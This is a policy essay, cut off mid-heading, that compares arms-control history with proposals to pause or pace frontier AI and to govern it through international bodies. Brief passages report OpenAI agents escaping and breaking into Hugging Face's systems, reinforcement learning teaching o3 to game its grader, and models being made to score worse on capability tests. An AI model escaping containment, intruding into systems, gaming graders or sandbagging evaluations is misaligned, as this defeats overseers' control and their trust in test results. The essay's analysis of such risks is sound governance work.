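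In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but could not prove it, and the scale of the Soviet weapons programme became clear only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too, the kind of assumption that turns a trust dilemma into a race. Members of the convention then spent six years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose company secrets.

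The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has the strongest checks of the three bans on weapons of mass destruction. Its inspectors watched members destroy more than 70,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023. Inspectors also visit commercial factories that handle listed chemicals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this control of ingredients a strong analogy for controlling AI chips.

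Cheating continued on a smaller scale. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators later found that its air force had used sarin in 2017 and chlorine in 2018. In 2018, Britain accused Russia of using a Novichok nerve agent to poison a former spy in Salisbury, months after inspectors had certified the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile. Members suspended some of Syria's rights, and many countries expelled Russian diplomats, but the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, penalized neither government. The convention allows any member to demand a surprise inspection almost anywhere in another's territory, but no member did so in its first 25 years.

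### How long agreements take

| Agreement | Talks began | Signed | Took effect | Years from first talks to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban | 1958 | 1963 | 1963 | 5 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965 | 1968 | 1970 | 5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1968 | 1972 | 1975 | 7 |
| ABM Treaty | 1969 | 1972 | 1972 | 3 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | 1993 | 1997 | 17 |
| INF Treaty | 1981 | 1987 | 1988 | 7 |
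| START I | 1982 | 1991 | 1994 | 12 |
| New START | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2 |

The median time from the start of talks to a treaty taking effect is six years. If the computing needed for a given AI ability falls by two-thirds a year, it falls by a factor of 3⁶, or 729, in that time. A training run that needs 29,000 chips for a hundred days when talks begin would need about 40 when the treaty takes effect.

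Agreements can be much quicker when the politics allow it. Once the United States and the Soviet Union stopped arguing about underground tests in July 1963, they finished the test ban in under two weeks. New START was quick partly because its negotiators could borrow from START I. But fast treaties have usually either left out difficult inspections or reused existing ones, and an AI treaty would have none to reuse. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that building the technical checks for data centres could also take a few years. That work can start before there is a treaty.

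Negotiators can also write a treaty that changes with the technology. In 2019, less than two years after the Salisbury poisoning, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichok agents to its lists without negotiating a new treaty. An AI agreement could let a technical committee lower the limit on training every few months. Governments would have to trust the committee with a good deal of power over their industries.

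### What AI has in common with these weapons

A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which few countries can make, much as a frontier model needs AI chips. Emery-Xu and colleagues think AI's physical infrastructure may be even easier to regulate than that of earlier technologies, because the supply of advanced chips depends on so few companies. Baker had argued earlier, in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), that with certain preparations, checking on AI would pose no worse problems than nuclear inspectors had already managed.

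The treaties also show that governments can reach an agreement without trusting each other. American and Soviet leaders negotiated the INF Treaty while their countries had thousands of warheads aimed at each other's cities. Each government feared nuclear war more than it feared foreign inspectors. If American and Chinese leaders came to fear losing control of AI in the same way, their rivalry would not rule out a deal.

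But China took no part in the American–Soviet missile treaties and has never accepted a limit on the size of its nuclear arsenal. It has cooperated with the United States on nuclear matters in other ways. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, traces this cooperation back to China's political opening in the early 1970s. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026) mentions the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and the talks on North Korea's weapons, both attempts to restrain other countries, as a foundation for future work. China and the United States also opened a joint centre near Beijing in 2016 to train people in protecting nuclear material. NTI (2026), an American nuclear security non-profit, says that strategic competition has since derailed official contacts on the subject, though experts from both countries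 met at the centre in July.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements. A neutron detector gives the same reading whoever holds it, and border guards can detect radiation from smuggled uranium, whereas a smuggled AI chip gives off no unusual radiation. The larger problem with AI is deciding what to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no comparable test can detect a harmful AI system before it does harm. Researchers who study the inner workings of models cannot yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

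Another difficulty is that a government can delete a model's weights but keep a copy on a drive, whereas an SS-20 missile was gone once the Soviet Union cut it up. The closest precedent for controlling the spread of software through export rules, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), is a 2013 decision by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates export controls. It added "intrusion software", used for hacking, to its control list. Security researchers protested that the wording also covered tools they needed to find and report flaws. Members narrowed it in 2017, and the United States did not publish its final rule until May 2022. The group was regulating only exports, which is easier than stopping people from making or copying software at home.

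Nuclear technology is used mostly by specialists, so few people notice when a treaty restricts it. Billions of people could use AI, so many more would notice a tight limit on chips. An AI agreement would therefore have larger drawbacks than missile agreements did, since missiles have no civilian use beyond launching satellites.

Private ownership is less of an obstacle than it seems. Governments brought chemical companies into the talks on the Chemical Weapons Convention and held trial inspections at their plants, and most firms accepted the result. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that companies are in some ways easier to bind than states, since a court can fine Google but not an army. They doubt this advantage will last, because they expect governments to take over more AI development as the technology becomes important to national power.

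They also point out that the danger from AI may grow differently from the danger of nuclear weapons. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after being attacked, another thousand warheads made little difference, so both could sign START without much risk. Nobody knows whether AI will reach a point where further improvements matter as little. If every improvement brings a real military advantage, countries will always be tempted to cheat, and one successful violation might leave the other side unable to retaliate.

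### Rules that inspectors can check

START limited missiles, bombers and warheads, which inspectors could count, and set rules for how to count them. In a joint paper that the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026, Shih and colleagues consider how to do the same for AI by turning broad goals into concrete claims that another country can check. For example, inspectors could eventually use the methods for checking data centres to test the claim that "no training run at this site exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP this year", but they could not test a claim as vague as "this company develops AI responsibly".

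The paper draws on past cooperation to explore what the United States and China could verify about AI, and takes the limits of such cooperation as seriously as the possibilities. It describes three approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Arms control has relied mostly on oversight, in which people visit sites and read documents. AI offers more scope for proof, because a computer can sometimes confirm a statement about a calculation without revealing the calculation.

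Shih and colleagues recommend more research and testing, collaboration with public authorities and companies to find arrangements both countries could accept, and joint development of verification tools both would trust, but they do not offer a draft treaty. They want this work done before more capable systems require more ambitious measures.

Cold War history gives some support to starting with joint research. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1974 limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but they left it unratified, largely because Americans doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 scientists from each country used their own instruments to measure a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The two governments then agreed on new verification rules and ratified the treaty in 1990. In a similar experiment for AI, each country might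 try to detect a forbidden training run in a data centre the other had set up for the purpose. This would risk few secrets, and failing to detect the run would also be informative.

### Whether great powers give up weapons they need

Emery-Xu and colleagues make the most serious historical argument against a treaty limiting the leading AI powers. They reviewed arms-control agreements since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute.

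They test this on three apparent exceptions. Biological weapons could harm the side that used them, and British analysts thought they added almost nothing to the deterrence hydrogen bombs provided. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit when the superpowers had little use for them there. The missile defences that the ABM Treaty limited would not have changed the balance of power then, and the United States withdrew in 2002, once such defences looked more workable. Other agreements fit the pattern. The INF Treaty left the United States and the Soviet Union with nuclear missiles on submarines and aircraft, and the test ban left them free to test underground.

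A weakness of the argument is that almost any weapon has some kind of substitute. After a country gives up a weapon, a historian can usually find another that did part of the same job, so it is hard to say what would count as an exception. The paper also overstates how unwilling major powers have been to allow invasive monitoring. American and Soviet inspectors spent years at each other's missile bases and factories. But they were checking finished weapons, and the paper's claim about research and development is harder to dispute.

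How well the precedent applies to superintelligence depends on whether leaders believe they could control it. One reason biological weapons were easy to renounce was that armies could not be sure of controlling them. A government with the same doubt about superintelligence would give up little by agreeing not to build it, and its armed forces could keep using less capable AI as a substitute. But if a government were confident of control, it would be giving up the most powerful weapon in history, and nothing in the record suggests that it would agree. A ban on superintelligence alone is therefore more consistent with history than a halt to all progress in AI. Even so, after renouncing biological weapons, whose military value was doubtful, the Soviet Union still built a vast secret programme to make them, knowing that there would be no inspections.

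## What a global pause or slowdown would require and cost

The history of arms control is more encouraging about a ban on superintelligence than about a halt to all AI progress, but governments could also choose a milder restriction than either. They would have to decide what to restrict, when to start, how long to continue and what would end the restriction. The proposals of 2025 and 2026 differ widely on these points.

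### What the proposals would limit

The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 would prohibit only superintelligence. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama promoted a case for a ban in June 2026. But nobody can tell before a training run whether it will produce a superintelligence, so governments enforcing a ban would have to forbid something they can measure in advance, such as training runs above a certain size. That would also rule out many models that are not superintelligent.

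*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter from AI employees, calls for an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown but does not yet call for a limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Pachocki wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards.

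That month Amodei proposed slowing down in three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. In November, he outlined American legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

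A 90-day wait would slow progress more if companies were moving faster. If a company builds a much stronger model every six months, and makes no other progress while it waits, the wait lengthens the cycle to nine months and cuts the pace by a third. If AI shortens the cycle to two months, the same wait cuts the pace by 60%.

Amodei still opposes a pause, for three reasons he gives in his November essay: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. A pause that China joined and kept would address only the first, and nothing in the essay suggests he would support one. He does want the United States to work with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

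Anthropic sounded more open to a pause in June, when it suggested "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or even pause AI development, according to Scientific American. The company mentioned the treaties on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model but gave few details. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he did not think the call was genuine. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* agreed with the warning but argued that the company had understated how hard the technology would be to control.

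In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, and developers could pass each one only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The criticism is fair as long as nobody has said where the limits are or who would judge the safeguards. But with a strict judge, such a limit could hold developers back for longer than a six-month pause.

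Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the fear of AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he now tentatively suggests that developers move quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of intellectual work, and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

| Proposal | What it limits | What triggers the limit | How long it lasts | What ends it |
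|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement | Superintelligence only | Nothing further; it would apply at once | No fixed term | Public support and scientific agreement on safety |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs, chips and some research | The treaty taking effect | No fixed term, possibly decades | Proven alignment methods and strong controls on misuse |
| Employees' letter | Nothing yet | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
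| Amodei's pacing plan | The speed of progress, especially of AI that improves itself | Recent acceleration and security incidents | Perhaps a year or two of added time | Evaluators' approval, one model at a time |
| OpenAI's rising limits | AI's ability relative to people's | A model reaching an agreed level | Until the developer meets the conditions | Adequate safeguards, followed by a higher limit |
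| Bostrom's late pause | Full deployment of AGI | AGI becoming available | Months to a few years | Little further safety to gain by waiting |

### What the draft treaty would forbid

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty is the only one of these proposals detailed enough to show what a long halt would involve. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they limit computation instead. Unauthorised work beyond the treaty's limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

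| Type of training | Computation | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed | Up to a week |
| New model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| New model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden | More than two years |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden | More than ten weeks |

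The times assume that the chips use fast, low-precision arithmetic and run at half their top speed. The limits are strict even by 2025 standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art that year, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times what the treaty would allow. People could keep using it and the 50 to 100 other models that had passed the limit by mid-2025, but could give them only modest further training.

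Under the treaty, a developer who wanted to train a model in the middle range would have to hand over the code, show inspectors the data and estimate the computation needed. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. A Brazilian university planning a run of 5 × 10²² FLOP, about five weeks' work for 16 H100s, would need permission from two foreign governments. The treaty allows exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses that its technical staff consider safe.

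#### Chips

Every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a registered building within 120 days. The register would list the chips' type, number, location and, where possible, serial numbers. Governments would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

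Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, but those with small clusters might have to move them into larger data centres. Factories could continue to make AI chips only if inspectors could track the chips, and governments could cap annual production so that no country built up a stockpile.

The treaty's most expensive rule may be that operators must switch off any AI chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. Since none of the technology for checking data centres is mature, enforcing this rule strictly could shut down much of the industry on the first day. Scher and colleagues would avoid this mainly by keeping inspectors on site and slowing the connections between chips. A short pause would be easier to verify. As Bostrom suggests, the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centres were idle.

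#### Research

Limits on chips and training would not be enough if researchers kept finding better methods, and a single new method sometimes brings a large jump in efficiency. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about seven. That is nearly two years' progress at the usual threefold improvement a year.

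The treaty would therefore restrict four kinds of research:

- training methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to spread training over unmonitored sites
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- better AI chip designs

Technical staff would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under supervision. Nobody could fund, publish or teach banned research. Work on a specific application, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities.

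The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside government. Courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from explaining the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them. Deciding what counts as banned research is harder. A better way to train a medical model may also improve a chatbot, and factories that make AI chips also make smartphone processors, so a ban on better manufacturing could slow progress in ordinary electronics.

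#### How the treaty would end

The treaty has no expiry date. The conditions for lifting it include proven alignment methods, general agreement that those methods would work on superintelligence, controls on misuse, and a single AI project that the whole world could monitor. Leaders could add other conditions, such as a plan for handling mass unemployment. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

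The draft is demanding largely because its parts depend on one another. The training limit would gradually become less effective without the research rules, and inspectors wouldn't know where to look for large training runs without the register. A government that accepted only the parts that were easy to win support for at home might take on much of the burden and get little protection.

### Choosing a yardstick

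Any slowdown also needs a measure of how advanced a model is. A limit on computation gets weaker as methods improve. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits in November, with perplexity as the shared measure.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, one word or part of a word at a time. Suppose the model gave the next three words of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, each just before the word appeared.

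1. The three probabilities multiply to 1/64.
2. The cube root of 1/64 is 1/4, which is the typical probability the model gave to the right word.
3. Perplexity is 1 divided by this number, so it is 4. On average, the model was as unsure as someone choosing between four equally likely words.

A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. A limit would bar companies from training a model with a loss below a certain number until they had shown they could understand and monitor such a model.

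Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December by publishing his company's own loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But loss does not capture what a model later learns through reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the figures behind this objection.

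| Model | Loss after pre-training | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, they could have built o3 but not GPT-4.5, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

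Kaplan also objects that companies could manipulate the number and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. The second point is serious, because reinforcement learning taught the experimental versions of o3 to follow their grader. Companies also measure loss with their own software, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' figures fall but not the figures themselves.

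A treaty could require everyone to use the same test, but developers would still have an incentive to cheat. Companies normally want their models to score well, but under a limit they would want them to seem worse than they are. A developer might leave the kind of writing used in the test out of the training data, so that the model predicted it badly but was just as good at programming. Tests of dangerous abilities have the same weakness.

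oaoage reports that Anthropic would combine measures of a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company had already proposed tracking how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. These measures are closer to the danger than perplexity, but outsiders cannot check them without access to the company. They may also become less reliable, since Kinniment and colleagues find that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

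Computation is still the most practical basis for a treaty, because inspectors can estimate it before a training run begins, and tests can show when the limit needs to change. Under the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors would test models trained within the limits, and the treaty's technical staff could lower the limits if the models were more capable than expected.

### What a year's delay could cost

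A delay could lead to more deaths if advanced AI would cure diseases. Amodei, who thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, mentions that his father died of a disease a few years before researchers found a cure.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in 6 million more deaths. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive. A year's delay would therefore prevent more expected deaths than it caused if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points (6 million ÷ 8.2 billion).

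If someone puts the risk at 10%, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it removes about 1/140 of that risk. If someone agrees with LeCun that the risk is below 0.01%, no delay is worthwhile, because even removing the whole risk would save at most 820,000 lives on average. Much of the disagreement about a pause is therefore about how large the danger is. On the same assumptions, a ten-year pause would result in 60 million deaths and would have to reduce the risk by about 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile.

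The result also depends on how much good AI would do. Bostrom uses a figure of 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence prevented nearly all of these deaths, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk by about 0.76 percentage points to break even.

Counting lives also gives a death at 85 the same weight as a death at 5. Suppose each person saved by AI would gain 15 years of life, and the average person alive has 40 years left. A year's delay would then lose 90 million years of life, compared with 328 billion in an extinction, and the break-even reduction in extinction risk would fall to about 0.03 percentage points. Including future generations would strengthen the case for delay, while including AI's other benefits, such as less poverty and illness, would weaken it.

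A pause might delay some cures by less time than the pause itself lasts. Under the draft treaty, doctors could still use existing models, and researchers could still build specialised medical ones. If those tools already produced promising drugs faster than hospitals could test them, a year without better general models might delay few cures. But Amodei expects the largest gains to come from more capable AI, and specialised tools may not replace it.

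The calculation's biggest omission is the possibility that a pause might not reduce the risk, or might even increase it. It gives the smallest reduction in risk that would justify a delay, but not whether a particular pause would achieve that reduction.

### When it would pay to stop waiting

In his paper, Bostrom uses the same trade-off to derive a rule for choosing when to launch superintelligence. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old.

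If the only choice were between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, and a safe launch raised average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching would increase life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. That holds for any *x* below about 97%. If a safe launch raised the average only to 60 years, *x* would have to be below one in three.

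The option of waiting for safer AI changes the answer. In Bostrom's simplest model, people have a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year (*m*₀ = 1/40), which would fall to about 0.07% after a successful launch (*m*₁ = 1/1,400). The chance of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls by a fixed fraction *g* each year. With *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), the best time to wait is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

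If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, the model recommends launching immediately. Roughly speaking, people should wait as long as the chance of catastrophe is falling faster than they are dying of other causes. Bostrom's formula gives these delays:

| Starting chance of catastrophe | Falls by 1% a year | Falls by 10% a year | Falls by 50% a year | Falls by 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
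| 10% | No delay | No delay | 1.6 years | 1.0 years |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Delays are longest when safety research makes steady, moderate progress, because very slow progress makes waiting nearly pointless and very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary. After the 9.4-year delay in the table, the system launched would still have a 19% chance of killing everyone.

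The model's constant death rate overstates the harm of waiting. It gives the right average lifespan but implies about 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, it drops by one percentage point in the first year. That is less than the model's 2.5% death rate but more than the actual 0.76%, so a short delay would be worthwhile at the actual rate.

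Bostrom also tries more realistic assumptions. The optimal delay is longer if people value distant years less or prefer not to risk the life they have, and shorter if society gives priority to the old, the sick and the poor. He expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers could then study the system they were worried about. He therefore recommends reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for a few months or years, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

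Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because it might escape or help design its successor, and because governments would then have to control the use of models as well as their training. The disagreement is largely about whether developers could safely keep an AGI in a laboratory while they studied it. The escape by OpenAI's agents in July is a reason to doubt that they could, though the agents' test environment was not built to contain an AGI.

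Bostrom's model considers only the interests of people alive today. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that other important factors would affect the best overall date. The model is therefore a poor basis for a policy of rushing, even if its numbers are right. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for rushing and calls that position "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

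### How a pause could backfire

#### Progress stored up for later

If governments stopped large training runs but researchers kept improving chips and methods, the first models after the pause could be far more capable than the last ones before it, and society would have had no chance to adjust to models in between. If methods became three times as efficient each year, then after five years a training run could match one that would have needed 243 times as much computing power before the pause (3⁵). Better chips would add to the jump.

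A six-month pause would store up much less, about a factor of 1.7. Scher and colleagues would limit research and chip production during a long halt so that less builds up. Governments could also raise the training limit in small steps once the halt ended. Both measures are reasonable, but they imply that a long pause on training alone may be more dangerous than either a short pause or a much broader one. Pacing has the advantage of avoiding most of this problem because progress continues, only more slowly.

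#### Advantages for cheats

A pause could also let less careful developers take the lead. Bostrom warns that if careful governments complied while others cheated or refused to join, development would continue in the least cooperative countries or in secret. An exemption for national security could shift development to militaries, with less public oversight.

The draft treaty leaves AI chips in place, so a country that broke it openly could start training quickly. Scher and colleagues considered having countries destroy the chips and the factories that make them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others time to respond, but the world would lose the use of existing AI. They chose inspections instead, which makes their treaty less disruptive but more dependent on catching violations quickly. Under pacing, a country that cheats has less chance to get ahead, because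 the countries that comply keep advancing.

#### More power for governments

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that stopping superintelligence would take something like global surveillance, and that even this might not work. The draft treaty is narrower, but it would still let governments track chips, question researchers and decide which ideas they could publish. An authoritarian government could use those powers against its critics.

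Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger but think racing is worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They suggest narrow legal powers, control by several countries and public reporting as protections.

Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close and someone could control it. If it is distant, people would give up freedoms now to avoid a concentration of power that might never come. The intrusion could also grow, because home computers would eventually become dangerous if methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues say monitoring those computers would be morally undesirable, and they present the research limits partly as a way to avoid such monitoring.

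#### Rules that suit the leading companies

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term means an industry shaping rules for its own benefit. Large companies can afford audits and permanent evaluators more easily than small ones, and a slowdown could make it harder for competitors to overtake the leading companies.

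The charge is a good reason to examine the details of proposed rules. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, let an independent agency choose the evaluators, and apply the strictest rules only to the most capable models, so that the leaders faced them first. But the charge does not show that the danger is invented, and it fits some proposals much better than others. *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, by Kanchwala, reported that Altman told critics in September that pacing does not mean stopping. OpenAI could therefore accept pacing. The draft treaty, however, would end the leading companies' most important work, so no company would seek it as a favour.

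#### Time that nobody uses well

Extra time helps only if researchers can learn something useful in it. Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak for that, but that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models.

Existing AI models may be able to do some of the safety research during a pause. In one open-ended safety project, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement in five to seven days, while two human researchers achieved 23% in a similar time, according to Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement*. If results like this hold up on harder problems, a pause that still let people use existing models could produce much more safety research than one in 2023 would have. Scher and colleagues doubt that AI will solve the central problems quickly, because early AGIs may be too weak and stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with the work.

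A long halt could also prevent some of the alignment research it is meant to allow. The draft treaty would end only after years of success in alignment, but researchers would have no new frontier models to test their methods on. Success on old models might not convince anyone that the methods would work on a superintelligence. The exceptions for safety work could help, but governments might have to use them more freely than the treaty's supporters would like.

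A fixed pause ends on schedule even if nobody has used it well. A pause that ends only when certain conditions are met gives companies a reason to fund safety research so they can resume development, but it might never end. Bostrom compares this danger to standing beside cold water, intending to swim but always deciding to wait a little longer. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would both have to agree to relax the limits, so a country that had fallen behind could block the change to protect itself, even after researchers had solved the problem that justified the pause.

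## Whether an international body should supervise development

Someone would have to run an agreement to slow or halt AI. Under the draft treaty, a developer would need approval from the member countries' authorities for a medium-sized training run. Altman and Brockman have not said who would decide whether a developer's safeguards were good enough for it to pass one of the rising limits they propose. A permanent international body could make such decisions. Proposals for one range from a committee that writes reports to a laboratory with the sole right to build the strongest models, and the powers that governments would hand over vary just as widely.

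| Job | Usual model | What governments would hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | Climate panel | Almost nothing |
| Set standards | Civil aviation agency | Some of their freedom to write their own rules |
| Certify countries | Civil aviation agency's audits | The right to regulate badly without losing trade |
| Inspect | Nuclear agency | Access to data centres and chip factories |
| License large training runs | No close model | The final say over what their companies may train |
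| Build advanced AI | CERN, the physics laboratory | Money and staff, and under a monopoly the right to build such AI themselves |

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, divides several of these jobs among four possible bodies: a commission to assess the science, an organisation to set standards and check compliance, a partnership to give poorer countries access to AI, and a joint project for safety research.

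### Assessing the science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has scientists review published research instead of doing its own. Governments then approve the main summary line by line, which makes it hard for them to dispute the conclusions. But a full round of reports takes about six or seven years, which is far too slow for AI.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve as individuals and do not represent governments. The panel publishes annual reports and shorter briefs, and the UN does not review or approve its findings, according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel may inform policy but not prescribe it, and it cannot make a company hand over evidence. Its remit excludes military AI.

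In its first report, in July 2026, the panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can do was doubling every four to seven months, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). At that rate, complexity would increase roughly three- to eightfold between annual reports.

Briefs can fill some of that gap. On 21 September the panel published one about the escape of OpenAI's agents, which had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel found that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that people would keep control. The brief took about two months, so UN bodies are not always slow, though experts can agree on a report much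 more easily than governments can on a rule.

Access to evidence is a bigger problem for such a panel than speed. Anthropic let METR see internal data but kept most of the best evidence from the public. A panel with no right to see such evidence depends even more on what companies choose to release.

### Setting standards and certifying countries

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards for air travel and audits how well each government enforces them. It cannot ground a plane, so the pressure to comply comes from other countries. In 2021 American regulators decided that Mexico's aviation authority did not meet the agency's standards, and for more than two years they barred Mexican airlines from adding flights to the United States.

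Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar system in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Their organisation would certify countries, not companies or models.

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for how a country oversees its AI developers.
2. The organisation examines each country's rules and how well it enforces them, then decides whether to certify it.
3. Certified countries refuse to import goods if AI from an uncertified country went into making them.
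4. They can also refuse to sell AI chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.

Each government would still regulate its own companies, and the organisation would not need to hold any model's weights. Suppose lax rules were worth $5 billion a year to a country, and exclusion from other markets would cost it $20 billion. The country would then be better off with strict rules if lax ones carried more than a 25% chance of exclusion.

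The import ban would be hard to enforce. As AI writes more of the world's software, nearly every product will contain something AI helped to make, and customs officers cannot tell which model was used. Trade pressure is also weakest against the largest economies, because few countries could stop buying American software or Chinese electronics. Since the scheme covers only civilian AI, a military project could continue. The scheme would therefore do more to spread good regulation to dozens of countries than to restrain the two leading ones.

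Some work on common standards has begun. Several governments have founded national institutes that test AI models, including Britain's AISI, and in November 2024 nine countries and the European Union linked theirs in a network. China was not a founding member. The institutes compare methods and run joint tests, but the network cannot compel a company to submit a model or a government to act on the results. AISI could test Kimi K3.1 Pro without anyone's permission because the model's weights were public. An institute generally needs the company's cooperation to test a closed model before release.

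### Inspecting data centres and licensing training runs

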